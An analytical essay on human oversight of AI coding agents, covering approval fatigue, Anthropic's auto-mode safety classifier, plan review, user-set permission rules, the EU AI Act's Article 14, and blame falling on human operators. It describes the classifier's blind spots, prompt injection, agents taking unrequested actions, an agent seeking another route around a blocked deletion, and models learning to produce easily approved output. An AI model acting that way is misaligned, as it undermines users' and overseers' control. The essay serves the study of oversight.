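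Approval prompts couple the user to the agent frequently and directly, but each exchange contains little information. The user sees a line of code and answers yes or no. If the command deletes a folder, the user can answer well only by knowing what the command does, whether the folder contains anything valuable and whether deleting it is part of the task. Few of those facts are on the screen, and the next prompt may arrive within seconds. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

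Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The figure by itself therefore doesn't show approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts. To find out whether people read the prompts, researchers have to include a command that people ought to refuse.

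### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research vendor, who worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered.

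The company compared their answers with those of auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks the dangerous ones. The published totals are enough to fill in this table:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

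Testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89.0 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster throughout.

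If either the tester or the check could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is 800 more than the tester alone and six more than the check alone (937).

The person adds so little partly because testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. If their errors had been unrelated, testers would have caught 13.6 per cent of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 16, but they caught only 5 per cent. Commands that got past the check probably looked harmless to people as well. This calculation assumes that people would review in the same way alongside a check. They might review more carefully if they saw only a few doubtful cases, or less carefully if they thought the check had already dealt with the danger.

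The study has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it announced the results along with its decision to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and some may have approved the dangerous command because they correctly assumed that it could do no harm in a test environment. Developers might be more careful on their own machines, so the gap between people and the automated check could be smaller in real work.

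Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and they may prefer manual approval for riskier work, which would make it look less safe than it is. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and the mode could affect which sessions are flagged.

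### How the automated check fails

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, describes a two-stage check. The first stage is a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. It missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. A slower second stage reconsiders the flagged actions. This cut false blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of missed dangerous actions to 17 per cent, in a sample of only 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. Designers of automated checks face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as human overseers.

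The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

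An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. In tests by an outside company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automated checks are better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation of the test result. He doubts that any check could stop an agent from following plausible setup instructions that install a malicious program. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

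### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of requests for a single permission, and Anthropic treats this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. They may do so because a plan is written in ordinary language, shows how the steps fit together and arrives while the user still has the goal in mind.

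But the refusal rate also depends on how often plans and commands need changing. As an invented example, suppose 42 per cent of plans and 0.5 per cent of commands do. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the problems and wrongly refuses 2.5 per cent of everything else would reject about 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of commands, despite being equally careful with both.

Plans probably do need changing more often. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who treated planning as a negotiation. The developers questioned the agent's choices, added details and revised the plan repeatedly, so rejecting a draft was an ordinary way to improve it. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by planting errors in plans and counting how many of the errors people catch.

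Even careful review of a plan gives limited control over the steps. Someone might approve "remove outdated files" without knowing which files the agent will delete. Yet several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated a good plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. Anyone who relies on the plan in this way will miss errors the agent makes by departing from it.

How often people review an agent's actions should therefore depend on whether those actions can be undone. A developer can inspect an hour of code edits at once, judge related changes together, and reverse the bad ones. Making a payment or deleting a database needs a check beforehand. Fewer prompts for reversible actions would leave people more attention for the ones they can't reverse.

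### What developers check and what they miss

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about working with AI agents. The developers set limits before the work began, planned with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. To save time, they skimmed its output and often treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most delegated small tasks, so the findings may not apply to agents that run for hours.

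*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) is more reassuring. Based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, it finds that developers plan before they build and validate everything the agent produces. Both accounts can be right, because checking the finished code is different from checking the agent's actions along the way. If an agent copies a password to an outside website, the finished code may contain no trace of it.

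Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how closely they review AI agents' code and the actions they approve. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not significant. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review actions less closely before approving them.

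Wu and colleagues found that 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of no such problem. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Knowledge of the risks may not be what makes people careless, since those who approve more freely may still run into more problems.

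In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions believed they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and over three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People may overestimate how careful they are, though, given that 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

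In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured oversight directly by having 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and contained a defect that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing rate and mouse movement did not distinguish the tasks where they caught the defect from those where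 they missed it, so more interaction with the agent did not mean better oversight.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a task with a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When the agent had produced one correct solution in between, they fixed one of 11. The second group had six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so this result needs repeating.

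### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents damage the abilities that overseers need. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow, then asks for approval one step at a time. The user has to simultaneously pursue a goal, judge each action's safety and keep track of the whole task. As agents do more of the work, users get less practice at it and become worse judges of the result. Mitchell and colleagues see this as the AI version of Bainbridge's ironies of automation.

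They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions, including whether they approve an output. A tired overseer may approve a confident summary without checking it. If training counts that approval as success, the model learns to produce more summaries that are easy to approve, which makes careful checking even less likely. This warning is plausible, but it rests on related findings about chatbots that flatter their users, not on measurements of this loop in AI agents.

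The evidence that oversight worsens within a session is stronger than the evidence for lasting damage. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence of lost skill, but that study couldn't separate the effect of AI from changes in patients and workload. The decline among Anthropic's testers occurred within a single session and might disappear after a night's sleep.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The coding experiment offers some support for their doubts, because people with more experience of AI agents did not catch more silent defects, although more skilled Python programmers did.

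Mitchell and colleagues recommend steps for both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers should ask for approval only where human judgement matters, group related actions, automate checks that need no judgement, and sometimes have people record their own view before seeing the agent's. Organisations should schedule breaks, rotate staff, keep people practising without AI, and remove output targets that penalise careful review. Reviewers should not benefit from approval.

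They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether overseers catch them. This measures oversight directly. It also makes errors more common, which could improve detection, though with more false alarms. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could turn into a performance score. People might then learn to find the planted errors but few others.

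### Limits set before the agent starts

Unlike most of these remedies, automated checks and preset limits still work when nobody is paying attention. The Next Web reports that Amazon combines fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent and narrower permissions for each task. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at the company, argues that people who are repeatedly asked to approve actions soon do the job poorly. According to the same article, none of Amazon's layers is foolproof. For example, an agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to reach the same result.

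Letting users write the rules can also go wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve or reject each action. A second saw only the actions that an AI model selected for approval. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

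| | Approved every action | AI model chose what to ask | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about unrequested actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved most of what the agent asked for. Yan first assigned people at random but later put all new recruits in the group that set rules, so the groups may have differed. The difference between that group and the group with the AI model was also not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

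People who had to approve every action did far better in this study than Anthropic's testers did. The day was short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. But an unrequested action isn't necessarily dangerous. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and they may have been glad of the call.

The AI model in Yan's experiment identified all seven unrequested actions, yet people approved 46 per cent of them. A check that refers doubtful actions to a person therefore depends on that person's judgment. Anthropic's check blocks the action first, and the agent then looks for a safer alternative or asks the user.

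Another approach is to predict what the user would permit. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues trained a system on 205 people's data-sharing choices. It predicted their decisions with 85 per cent accuracy. However, a system that learns from approvals can learn a tired user's habit of approving everything. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

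### What Article 14 requires

Some laws require human oversight whether or not anyone has shown that it works. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

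These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An ordinary coding assistant is not usually a high-risk system, so Article 14 would not generally apply to the permission prompts described above, but it could apply to an agent that ranks job applicants.

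Article 14 goes further than a bare requirement for human approval, since it covers noticing and judging errors as well as overruling them. But it relies partly on overseers being aware of automation bias, and such awareness has not reliably reduced the bias. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could provide clear displays, training and a stop button and still have overseers who approve nearly everything.

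### Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also found that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the system. He says the public should then be able to review that case.

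*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the second criticism to AI in general. It compares the vague promise of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because the phrase makes a system sound safe without saying what the person does. Organisations can also have a legal reason to add a nominal human reviewer, since the EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

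One reply to Green is that human oversight can be improved if institutions plan for its failure. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes safeguards borrowed from democratic government, such as collective decisions, limited terms and outside scrutiny of the overseers. He and Green partly agree, since both want institutions to check human oversight.

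Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list others, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the people it affects with dignity and slowing a process down. A benefits officer who rarely corrects an algorithm may still matter to a claimant who wants a person to hear their case. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should state which role they want the person to fill and design the whole system to support it.

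These replies weaken the case for removing people from decisions, but they don't meet Green's demand for evidence when the stated purpose is safety. By that standard, someone who relies on step-by-step approval to stop dangerous commands would have to explain why it should work better than it did for Anthropic's testers. The automated check would also need evidence, preferably from someone other than its vendor.

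### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and its makers at that person's expense. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and Air France flight 447.

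In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator had been watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had given her a monitoring job that people are known to do badly. US accident investigators blamed her failure to monitor the road, but they also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

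Permission prompts could produce the same result for users of AI agents. A log would record that the user approved the command that deleted the database, but it might not record that this was the fifty-first prompt of the session or that the command's effects were hard to understand. IBM has called reliance on a human in the loop "liability laundering", according to The Next Web. Amazon's answer is to hold whoever deployed the agent responsible for what it does. This is fairer if that person also chose the agent's permissions, but it could create another crumple zone if an employer chose them.

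Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations assign people oversight only if they also give them the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. It also recommends giving independent reviewers access to incident records. For permission prompts, those records should include how many requests the user had already answered and what each one showed, so that a reviewer can judge whether the user had a realistic chance of catching the error.
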